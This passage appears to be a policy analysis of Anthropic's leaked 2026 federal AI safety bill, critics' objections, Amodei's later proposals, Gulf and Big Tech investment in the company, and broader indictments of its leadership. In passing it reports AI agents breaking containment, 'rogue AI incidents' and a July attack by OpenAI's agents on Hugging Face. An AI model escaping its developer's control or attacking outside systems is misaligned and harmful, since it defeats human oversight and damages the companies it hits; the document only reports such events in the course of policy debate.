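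Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These figures match California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found similarly high thresholds in every current US bill.

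Anthropic's draft is unusual in using the threshold figures as the test for stopping a model, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. In California's SB 53, the figures help define which risks a developer must plan for. Suppose an evaluator concluded that a model would probably help someone build a pandemic virus within a year. Under the options Anthropic listed in June, an agency could seek a ban because of that "significant risk". Under the October draft, the Commerce Department might have to wait until the disaster was close.

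*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), published in Transformer, described the remaining steps for blocking a model. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could not rely on their finding alone and would have to make its own detailed case to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

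| Working part | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Commerce must win a court order by proving imminent catastrophic risk | Gives the government emergency power to halt dangerous models | Relies on fines, while state courts keep their general power to issue orders |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce, certify themselves and may take payment from the labs if it doesn't depend on the result | Must meet standards and hold a licence | None required |
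| Updating the rules | Commerce cannot set safety standards, so Congress would have to pass a new law | Gives an agency strong powers to write rules | Leaves most of the content of safety plans to the companies |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending models | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, but does not stop states from suspending models | Would largely give way to either federal bill |

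The draft improved on FRONTIER in places. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked its requirement that developers employ auditors continuously, and its better rules on what auditors could see. But Hashim thought that, with AI moving so fast, it was indefensible to override state laws while preventing the Commerce Department from setting standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, told him that Congress should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

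### The objections

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI made the most detailed attack. He wrote that some parts were sensible but that he had felt "viscerally angry" while reading the bill. He objected that it would stop states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe, leave that power to the federal government alone, and make it extremely hard to use. He concluded that a court would probably find it harder to restrict a frontier model under Anthropic's bill than under existing law. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same complaint.

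A lawsuit under way that month supports the complaint to some extent. Zvi reported that eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place. If Anthropic's draft became law, a state court might no longer be able to grant such a request.

Calvin also objected that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. A defender could answer that Commerce would already have proved the danger to the public, but that proof would only show that the danger passes the threshold. A model that might kill 51 people and one that might kill everyone would both meet it, and the draft does not tell the judge to treat them differently.

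In June, Anthropic had said that only a federal law at least as strong as its framework could justify overriding state laws. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not override any of them. The change is clearest in the rules for evaluators. Anthropic had suggested licences and pooled funding in June, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves and take money from the labs they examined. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

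Bores also asked how anyone could watch the summer's rogue AI incidents and still think the June ideas were sufficient. Zvi, writing the day after the leak, was angriest about the timing. He thought Anthropic was trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to cancel important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. FRONTIER had been a compromise, and he saw no reason for a company founded on safety to offer less after months of growing public worry. In his view, Anthropic did not need to concede so much because Democrats looked likely to gain seats.

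#### Why Anthropic would write such a bill

Zvi, Hashim and the journalist Kelsey Piper thought Anthropic was afraid of what the Trump administration might do to it. Bullock described the same fear more sympathetically. The draft was weaker than FRONTIER mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a president hostile to one AI company could most easily abuse, so even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit them.

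The June shutdown makes this explanation plausible, but it covers only part of the draft. Distrust of the White House would explain why the draft makes a federal agency go to court, but not why it stops California or New York from acting, since the president doesn't control their courts or legislatures. If anything, a company that feared an erratic federal government should have wanted states to keep some power. The bar on state action is easier to explain as an attempt to protect the company's business.

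#### Bullock's more favourable reading

Bullock gave Anthropic "some credit" for proposing a "pretty reasonable" safety bill, which he said was more than other frontier labs had done. Anthropic had also benefited from comparison with its rivals in the debate over SB 1047.

Bullock's verdict looks generous next to his earlier writing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) assessed the discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER and called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Anthropic's bill was weaker than FRONTIER and restricted the states more, yet his first remarks about it focused on its other weaknesses. But he also said Anthropic didn't deserve too much credit, and hoped it would support the more ambitious bills he expected in the coming months. After reading Calvin's comments, he added that it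 was "kind of wild" for the bill not to require the government to license auditors.

### Anthony Cimino's reply

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded publicly by 19 October, three days after the leak. He said that lawmakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared a draft with a few congressional offices. The draft left out some things the company wanted, including Amodei's newer ideas on slowing the pace of AI, which it did not yet know how to turn into law. Cimino then addressed four criticisms, and Zvi replied on each.

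Cimino said any federal override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and pointed out that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and it preserved liability under state common law. But he acknowledged that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", and promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state powers untouched. Zvi thought this was better than defending the text, but still unacceptable, because the proposed federal standard was not strong.

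Cimino compared the court order with how officials handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Zvi replied that workplace accidents don't threaten permanent loss of control over the future. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick right of appeal. He pointed out that the government had already done the first part to Anthropic in June, haphazardly and in a way that damaged relations with American allies.

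Cimino was more willing to reconsider the threshold. He noted that it came from California law but said it was probably time to look at it again. Zvi's example was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said it would trigger nothing because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. He is right about blocking a model but seems to be wrong about reporting, because Cimino said the draft required developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, noted that no incident the leading labs had recently disclosed had reached the threshold.

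Cimino addressed whether Anthropic had learned from the summer's incidents by citing the reporting rule and a provision that would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release. Zvi called the court provision "a big improvement". Cimino also said Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators, ways to prevent evaluator shopping, and policies for adjusting the industry's pace.

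On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part on state laws and keep discussing the rest. If Anthropic rewrote the bill, it kept the new version private. Baker Botts still described an "early, private draft" on 5 November, and Bullock still judged the company by the October text at the end of November. The change outsiders could see was in Amodei's next essay.

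### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) listed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and other rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

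Several of these principles address objections to the October draft. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", a much broader test than imminent mass casualties. He also wanted a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary decisions, which suggests he would let an agency decide. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that federal law would set minimum requirements and that states could pass stricter ones. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. The June framework had allowed Congress to override some state laws in return for a strong federal one, so Amodei was now offering the states more than Anthropic had before the backlash.

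His speed limit was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is shorter, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it could grow over time. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". If training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would still allow four to six generations of models a year, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. Real training takes much longer, so the waits may not slow anyone much at today's speed, but they would matter more if AI made the rest of the cycle very short.

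Anthropic had also put off training its next model until January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic moved staff to this work and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

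Safety advocates remained unconvinced. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported their responses and one from Rep. Greg Casar, who wanted a ban on superintelligence.

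Zvi accepted that Amodei was treating his principles as a minimum and opposing broad preemption, but still doubted Anthropic's overall strategy. Bullock, whose reading in October had been the most favourable, was now much harsher. He called the essay "very good" but said Anthropic should be judged by its actions. He said it had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which did none of the things Amodei described, and he did not believe Anthropic had written that bill by mistake. He proposed that someone draft the law Amodei had outlined and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supported it.

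Bullock went too far in claiming that all of Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company that wants as little oversight as possible. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that it sided with Encode on a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to. But those were state bills, and his point still holds for federal legislation. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

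### Whether the criticism moved Anthropic

The backlash most plausibly changed Anthropic's position on state laws. Cimino promised new wording within three days of the leak, before the November election and in direct reply to critics. Amodei went further six weeks later, but by then he had another reason to do so. Democrats, who had resisted overriding state laws, had won both houses of Congress, and an offer to limit the states would have gained Anthropic less support in the Congress due to meet in January.

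The backlash may also have contributed to the broader power to block models, since critics had attacked the imminence test and the court procedure in detail. It probably had less influence on the waiting period, because Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out how to write such ideas into law.

There is little reason to think the bill's critics caused the training delay. They had asked Anthropic to change or disown the bill, and none of the leading objections to it concerned Anthropic's training schedule. Amodei presented the delay as a precaution. General pressure may have contributed, since Jacob Coxon's resignation, METR's finding that Anthropic's research was accelerating and the protests at the share sale all came in the three months before it. Amodei may also have wanted an example to accompany his essay,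 but none of this is evidence against his account.

### A poor fit with the charge of gentleness

The AI safety community responded almost as soon as it could. Anthropic had kept the draft private, and several critics had read it by the day after Politico published it. Their language was as severe as any they had used about the company. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", and Calvin called it "absurd". Transformer, whose main funder has Anthropic ties, had joined the criticism by Monday. Critics also made specific demands. Bores wanted the override of state laws removed, and Bullock eventually set a public test that Anthropic could fail.

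The people who responded were mostly policy specialists who read bills professionally, so the episode reveals little about researchers who hope to work at Anthropic or receive grants from its staff. The draft was also unusually easy to criticize because critics could compare its text with a stronger bipartisan bill and with the promises Anthropic made in June.

In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had also wanted to limit most enforcement before a catastrophe, with an exception for imminent risk. Max Tegmark attacked that letter, but the bill's author welcomed most of it. By October 2026 the company's position on this point had changed little, but the response had become much harsher. In 2024 the main alternative to Anthropic's position was OpenAI's outright opposition, and the dangers were mostly predictions. By 2026 lawmakers had written a stronger bill themselves, and AI agents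 had broken into real companies. Anthropic's ties to the AI safety community had not weakened in those two years, and the money its staff might one day give away had grown enormously, so the ties cannot explain why critics were gentler in 2024.

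## Investment from Gulf states and large technology companies

In 2024, Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to drop identity checks on large customers of computing clusters, among other changes. Amazon rents out such clusters and had by then invested $4 billion in Anthropic. In a long forum post in November 2025, a critic of the company argued that the checks would hardly have affected Anthropic and that it opposed them for Amazon's benefit. No public document shows Amazon asking for the checks to be removed, and Anthropic rents so much computing power that it would have had to go through them too. Still, this is perhaps the most specific claim that an outside investor shaped Anthropic's position on a safety rule.

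### What outsiders invested

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, $2.75 billion in March 2024 and $4 billion in November 2024. It took no board seat, according to Investor.bg's *Amazon ще инвестира още 4 млрд. долара в Anthropic*, but Anthropic agreed to train and run its largest models on Amazon's chips. Google bought a 10% stake alongside a large cloud contract, then promised another $2 billion in 2023.

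Gulf governments invested later through state-controlled funds. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages more than $580 billion. The AI group G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm, in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported.

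The table lists the main investments. When a Gulf fund joined a round with other investors, the amount shown is the size of the whole round.

| Date | Investor | Sum | Terms or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google | A 10% stake, then a promise of $2 billion | Large cloud contract |
| September 2023 to November 2024 | Amazon | $8 billion in three parts | No board seat, and Anthropic uses Amazon's chips |
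| September 2025 | QIA, with more than a dozen others | $13 billion round | Valued Anthropic at $183 billion |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion | Cloud contract with Microsoft |
| February 2026 | MGX (as a co-leader), QIA and others | $30 billion round | Valued Anthropic at $380 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets milestones | Anthropic to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in ten years |
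| May 2026 | MGX, QIA and others | $65 billion round | Valued Anthropic at $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Google, Nvidia, AMD and four other technology companies | $26 billion | Private purchase at the flotation price |

The April terms come from InterCapital, an asset manager. Google invested another $10 billion and promised up to $30 billion more, part of which it provided in the November purchase, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

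Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus in October 2026 and amended it in November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company after the IPO and Google 13.7%. Amazon also owns loans that it can exchange for shares. Exchanging them all would raise its stake to 23.8%, but it chose to stay within an ownership cap.

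The Gulf stakes are harder to measure. The prospectus identifies only Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, as significant outside holders, and investors with less than 5% generally aren't named. A spokesperson for Abu Dhabi's MGX told The National that the firm's stake had gained roughly $20 billion by the close of the first day's trading (*Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Anthropic was then worth about $1.75 trillion, so MGX probably owned between 1% and 5% of it. If MGX first invested in February 2026, it must have paid at least $5.5 billion for its shares to gain that much, and probably more.

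### From the Saudi refusal to the 2025 memo

In March 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers while administrators were selling FTX's stake in the company. Anthropic executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report that The Block relayed. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale but had the right to reject buyers.

Anthropic was considering Mubadala, a UAE fund owned by Abu Dhabi, as a buyer at the same time. Semafor later wrote that Anthropic had "initially ruled out taking the region's money", which seems too broad, since the refusal CNBC reported covered Saudi Arabia and Anthropic was willing to consider Mubadala.

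Amodei wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them. In July 2025, Wired obtained a Slack message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" available and thought staying on the frontier would be much harder without that money, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

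He wrote that the money would "enrich dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". He expected accusations of hypocrisy. He also recognized that investors who might join future rounds would gain some soft power, making their later requests harder to refuse, and he worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without further concessions. He proposed to find out how much it could raise without them and to "hold firm" if investors asked.

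According to the summary of his memo in Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, Amodei wanted narrow, purely financial stakes that gave Gulf governments no hold over the technology. He objected more strongly to training the largest models in Gulf data centres, which he thought most rivals had come to accept. The distinction makes sense because a shareholder who dislikes a company's decisions can complain or sell, while a government that hosts a data centre could cut its power or seize the chips. But his own point about soft power weakens the distinction, since a fund that holds only shares can still attach conditions to its next investment.

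QIA invested about six weeks later. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and for writing code (*Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round*, 2025). QIA invested again in February and May 2026 (Darasha, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). MGX joined both rounds and bought more shares when Anthropic went public. It also co-led the February round, a more prominent role than the memo's description of narrow stakes would suggest, though leading a round doesn't by itself give an investor control.

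### How investors could affect safety

**Outside investors have little voting power over Anthropic.** Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explained that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, although shareholders have some power over the Trust itself. Amazon's 14.7% of the company makes up 33.9% of the non-voting class, so that class is about 43% of all shares. Even if MGX owned almost 5% of Anthropic, all of it in voting shares, it would have only about 4.4% of the votes.

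An investor can have power without votes, however, if it can hire a lab's employees or limit the computing power it supplies to the lab. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and within days the board lost the dispute and Altman returned.

Dependence on chips and cloud services is the greater concern. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, up from 11% in 2023. These companies supply its computing power, collect much of what its customers pay and sell competing AI. They can also see its prices and commercial terms. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that they may consider these when deciding how much computing power to give it, and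 warns that "conflicts of interest" could affect its access.

By early 2026, Anthropic's long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion, more than three times the cash and short-term investments it held that June. If Anthropic stopped training for six months because it couldn't show that its next model was safe, it would still owe Amazon about $5 billion for that period, assuming it had to spend its $100 billion commitment evenly over ten years. It could use the computers to serve customers with older models, but that would cover the cost only if customers kept paying for models that rivals were overtaking.

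In its first RSP, in 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The forum critic found that Anthropic had dropped this promise from later versions without announcing the change. The company delayed training its next model for about six weeks in November 2026, so these commitments don't prevent a short delay. Nobody outside the company knows whether it could afford a long one.

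**Amodei's worry about the next funding round has become less pressing.** Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and can now sell shares to the public, so it has less need to please any one fund than it did in July 2025. Public shareholders may dislike expensive delays just as much as the funds do, though.

Investors also expose Anthropic to political pressure. During the Pentagon dispute, Fortune (2026) reported that some investors were unhappy with Amodei's hard line and disagreed about how much harm it would do. The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, but the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Read broadly, that label could have stopped Defense Department contractors, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from using Anthropic's products. Amodei held firm, which is good evidence that investors did not control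 him on that question.

There has been no comparable public test of whether Gulf investors influence Anthropic. The obvious test would be chip exports, because US rules on advanced chips affect how much computing power the UAE can buy, and Anthropic has lobbied for strict controls. The forum critic claimed that Anthropic had backed an earlier export rule partly to keep OpenAI from getting Saudi investment, but called this speculative. If Anthropic began asking for looser rules for the Gulf, its critics would have reason to suspect MGX's influence.

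### What the safety community said

The technology press criticized the memo within days. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an "ethical reversal", and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused Amodei of ignoring his conscience for money.

The critical forum post, published four months later, discussed the Gulf investments in a section on weak governance. The discussion was mainly about whether Anthropic would resist investors who wanted something in return. The critic thought the company's opposition to identity checks in SB 1047 proved that it would not. One reader included the Gulf money in a short list of actions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's mission, along with the frontier releases and Jack Clark's remarks on the RAISE Act, and thought Anthropic had probably given its staff an explanation for each.

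This criticism came more slowly than the reaction to Claude 3 or the draft federal bill, and there was less of it. The critic urged staff to press for stronger governance, but no prominent safety group appears to have asked Anthropic to refuse the Gulf money or publish the terms of the investment. In speed, volume and demands, this is one of the better examples of gentle scrutiny.

The AI safety community may have had reasons besides fear of losing grants for going easy on Anthropic over these investments. A Qatari fund with a small stake has no obvious connection to a model escaping control, and human rights groups would be more natural critics of enriching dictators. But Amodei himself had linked the issue to AI safety when he warned about authoritarian governments gaining powerful AI. People who took that warning seriously had reason to ask what he would do if the UAE's national security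 adviser wanted a favour through MGX.

People in AI safety gave more attention to the technology companies, but mostly to what their money funded. Nathan Calvin complained about Anthropic's huge computing deals, and an essay on an effective altruism forum objected that Anthropic had moved from cautious research towards commercial products for Amazon. Neither complaint was mainly about whether Amazon or Google could interfere with a safety decision.

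### OpenAI's investors

MGX's investments allow an unusually close comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. It co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, after joining a $20 billion round at xAI in January. The objection that a safety-minded lab should not take money from an authoritarian government applies equally to Anthropic and OpenAI. No clear example has come to light of a writer condemning OpenAI's deal with MGX while excusing Anthropic's, and the scarce comment on Anthropic's Gulf money may simply reflect a lack of interest in who owns the labs.

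OpenAI's other Gulf ties go further. It is working with G42, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank on a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Amodei considered this kind of arrangement more dangerous than selling shares, so safety writers could fairly criticize it more harshly. They would have to object to the location of the computing power, though, because an objection to accepting Gulf money would also apply to Anthropic.

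Critics had complained about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for much longer. Amodei had seen the advantages of Microsoft's backing himself. According to the journalist Karen Hao, when Microsoft supplied OpenAI with a supercomputer of ten thousand Nvidia chips as part of its investment, he wanted to use all of them to train GPT-3. He and Anthropic's other founders later left OpenAI, and accounts of the split often cite their unease about its "increasingly commercial focus". The forum critic wrote that Anthropic had become about as commercial as the company they left.

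There are good reasons to judge Anthropic's position more mildly than OpenAI's in 2023. Microsoft was then OpenAI's only cloud provider, while Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and sells Claude through all three. If one of them tried to punish Anthropic for delaying a model, Anthropic could move some of its work to the others. But few companies could replace the computing power it has agreed to buy. Anthropic's two largest suppliers also together own more than a quarter of the company and profit when it grows quickly.

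### Whether Anthropic needed the money

The best defence of taking this money is that a frontier lab cannot otherwise raise enough. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating losses of more than $8 billion. Its rivals were taking Gulf money, and Evans (2025), a technology analyst, described Amodei as reasoning that he was in a race for capital and had to keep up. Anyone who accepts the case for a careful lab at the frontier should want Anthropic to have the money to stay there. Refusing MGX might also have left that fund with more to invest in OpenAI and xAI.

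The prospectus makes this defence weaker for 2026 than for 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $112.4 billion in cash on 30 June 2026. Without the $65 billion it raised in May, it would still have had at least $47 billion. It could therefore have turned away the Gulf funds that month and stayed at the frontier for some time, although its $417 billion of commitments explain why it wanted more. Amodei couldn't have counted on having that much cash in July 2025, when Anthropic was worth far less and its growth was uncertain.

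The usual objection is that this argument would justify taking money from anyone. If a rival's willingness to accept an investor is reason enough for Anthropic to do the same, the least scrupulous lab decides who may own shares in every lab. Seven months after the memo, Anthropic used similar reasoning about its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with a race to the top.

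Amodei's reasoning limits what investors may ask for, but not who they may be. Under that rule, Anthropic could have accepted investment from a Saudi fund that wanted only shares, which it refused to do in 2024. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has kept to the limit, because they do not know what the Gulf funds requested or what the company agreed to. Publishing any side agreements with state-controlled investors would let them check much of this.

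Amodei also argued in the memo that a company can, without contradicting itself, favour a ban on something and still do it once the ban has failed and everyone else is doing it. That position is reasonable if the company keeps campaigning for the ban. A law limiting foreign governments' stakes in frontier labs would also bind OpenAI and xAI, so supporting one would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

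## General indictments of Anthropic and the company's reply

Most critics of Anthropic objected to one act at a time, such as a model release, a rewritten rule or a draft bill. Between September 2025 and October 2026, three people used many such acts to make a general case against the company. A forum writer blamed its founders for helping to start the AI race. Mikhail Samin argued that nobody should trust its leaders unless its governance changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed nine things Anthropic had done in a year and asked, in effect, what kind of company it was.

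### The founders as "moderate accelerationists"

The forum writer argued in September 2025 that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI while at OpenAI and had justified this as safety work. The best evidence comes from the founders' own papers and Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He reasoned that the lead would give researchers time to make the model safe before less careful companies caught up.

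In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. The writer objects that this drew competitors' attention to the value of building bigger models. The objection is strong because it uses the founders' own reasoning. If they needed a lead to do safety research, publishing the paper helped rivals catch up.

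The writer's weakest claim is that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The writer calls the number of years a guess. Hao reports that Google's executives declined to invest heavily in language models even after GPT-3, which supports the claim. But she also reports that rivals changed course only after ChatGPT, which came out almost two years after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Their work on GPT-3 made ChatGPT easier to build and persuaded DeepMind to spend more on language models, so they bear some responsibility. How much depends on what OpenAI would have done without them, and other senior people there also wanted to scale.

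The writer admits the essay is not a balanced analysis and leaves out good things Anthropic's people have done. It also has more to do with the founders' judgment in 2019 and 2020 than with whether the company keeps its word today.

### Samin's case against the leadership

Samin's November 2025 post included many of the accusations from earlier sections, such as the disputed promise not to lead, the identity checks in SB 1047, Jack Clark's remarks on New York's RAISE Act and the commitments withdrawn from the RSP. His main addition was the argument that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning from events, their changes of mind would look like a random walk, sometimes towards more caution and sometimes towards less. Instead, he wrote, they kept moving in OpenAI's direction. He concluded that they changed their minds when it suited them and misled people about it.

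Part of this reasoning is sound, since a company that can foresee loosening a rule under competition should promise less in the first place. But the pattern depends on which changes Samin counted. The lobbying he described concerned Europe, SB 1047, the RAISE Act and federal preemption, and he gave no section to SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed less than three months earlier. He listed commitments that Anthropic had removed from the RSP but not the threshold for AI research that it had added. The drift could also have come from competition, which pushes every decision the same way, rather than from dishonesty. That would still be a good reason not to rely on the company's promises.

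His best evidence is in Anthropic's published documents, because anyone can compare versions of the RSP and see which promises the company withdrew.

Samin also asked how Anthropic would recognize that AI was very hard to make safe, and what it would then do. In March 2023 the company had written that it should assume AI might prove very hard to make safe until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, and that if it did, Anthropic's role would be to "sound the alarm". Samin contrasted this with Amodei's remark in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be impossible to control. The two statements are compatible, because a problem can be very hard without being impossible. But Samin's question was a good one, because Anthropic had told the public little about what evidence would lead it to call for a halt.

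Samin's weakest evidence comes from people he did not name. He said that Clark had pressed Representative Jay Obernolte in December 2024 to override state AI laws, and that Anthropic's representatives had privately opposed mandatory safety policies in Europe. One reader replied that the first claim was impossible to assess without knowing what Obernolte already thought and exactly what Clark had said. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, which would override some state laws, makes the claim about Clark more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Samin may have had good reasons to protect his sources, but readers could not check what those sources had told him.

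### What readers demanded of Samin

Many readers who objected to the post accepted part of its case. One wrote that there was "a bunch of evidence" of "various shady things" and that somebody should collect it in one place. He still thought the post was mainly an attempt to lower trust in Anthropic, and he advised people to read it as a set of links and ignore most of the narrative. He wanted Samin to say what standard of conduct Anthropic had failed to meet and whether other AI labs, or companies in general, met it.

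As an example, this reader cited Samin's claim that Anthropic was now basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI. The reader asked whether Samin knew how the two companies divided their staff, computing power and executives' time, or had simply noticed that both sold products. The reader would have preferred fewer accusations with better support.

Some of his criticism was less fair. He speculated that Samin's suspicion of powerful institutions might stem from his nationality, and another reader objected to the psychoanalysis. He also acknowledged that his standards made criticism harder, and that the community had tended to trust Anthropic too easily. These admissions are notable support for the charge of gentle scrutiny because he was arguing against one of Anthropic's harshest critics.

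An AI safety researcher thought it was a mistake to ask whether one could trust a company made up of executives, staff, trustees and investors, but he believed that most Anthropic staff trusted its leaders too much. He thought those leaders had been either dishonest about the disputed promise or negligently bad at predicting their own behavior. But he thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, so he accepted one of Samin's central accusations but rejected the conclusion that people should not work there.

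An Anthropic employee replied that he had non-public information that pointed to very different conclusions, and that some of Samin's sources had lied about the company before. Another reader complained that the employee was in effect asking people to defer to him. Both the employee and Samin were asking readers to rely on evidence that readers could not see.

Samin answered that "untrustworthy" can be an accurate description of a complicated organization, and asked critics to point out specific errors. He removed a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee after learning that it was someone else's recollection of a private conversation, and apologized to readers. He also narrowed his wording about how Amazon's influence related to the Gulf investments.

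His requests were modest compared with his accusations. He asked people considering non-safety jobs at Anthropic to weigh the evidence, and asked its staff to consider either stopping work on more capable models or pressing for better governance. One reader pointed out that these requests left most of his audience with nothing to do.

#### Whether critics of OpenAI faced the same test

The reader who wanted clearer standards had also complained about Samin's earlier criticism of Red Queen Bio, a biotechnology company linked to OpenAI. He thought Samin had put alarming phrases beside OpenAI's name without explaining the danger. This suggests he did not make such demands only of Anthropic's critics. However, he disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares and that he was a friend of Red Queen Bio's founders, so he had his own reasons to object to the earlier criticism.

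The discussion as a whole was less even-handed. Samin wrote that other frontier AI companies were "even worse" than Anthropic, and the people who examined his claims about Anthropic did not challenge this. Another commenter wrote that OpenAI had violated most of its safety commitments, and the person who replied disputed his theory of human nature but not this accusation. However, an OpenAI employee defended both companies, saying that much of the criticism of each was based on naive views of the world.

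There are innocent explanations for the difference. By late 2025 journalists and former employees had written extensively about OpenAI's broken commitments, so readers may have thought the matter settled. Passing remarks also get less attention than the main argument of a long post. But if Samin's readers considered a comparison with other companies essential, they should have asked for evidence about those companies as well as Anthropic.

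### Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's answer

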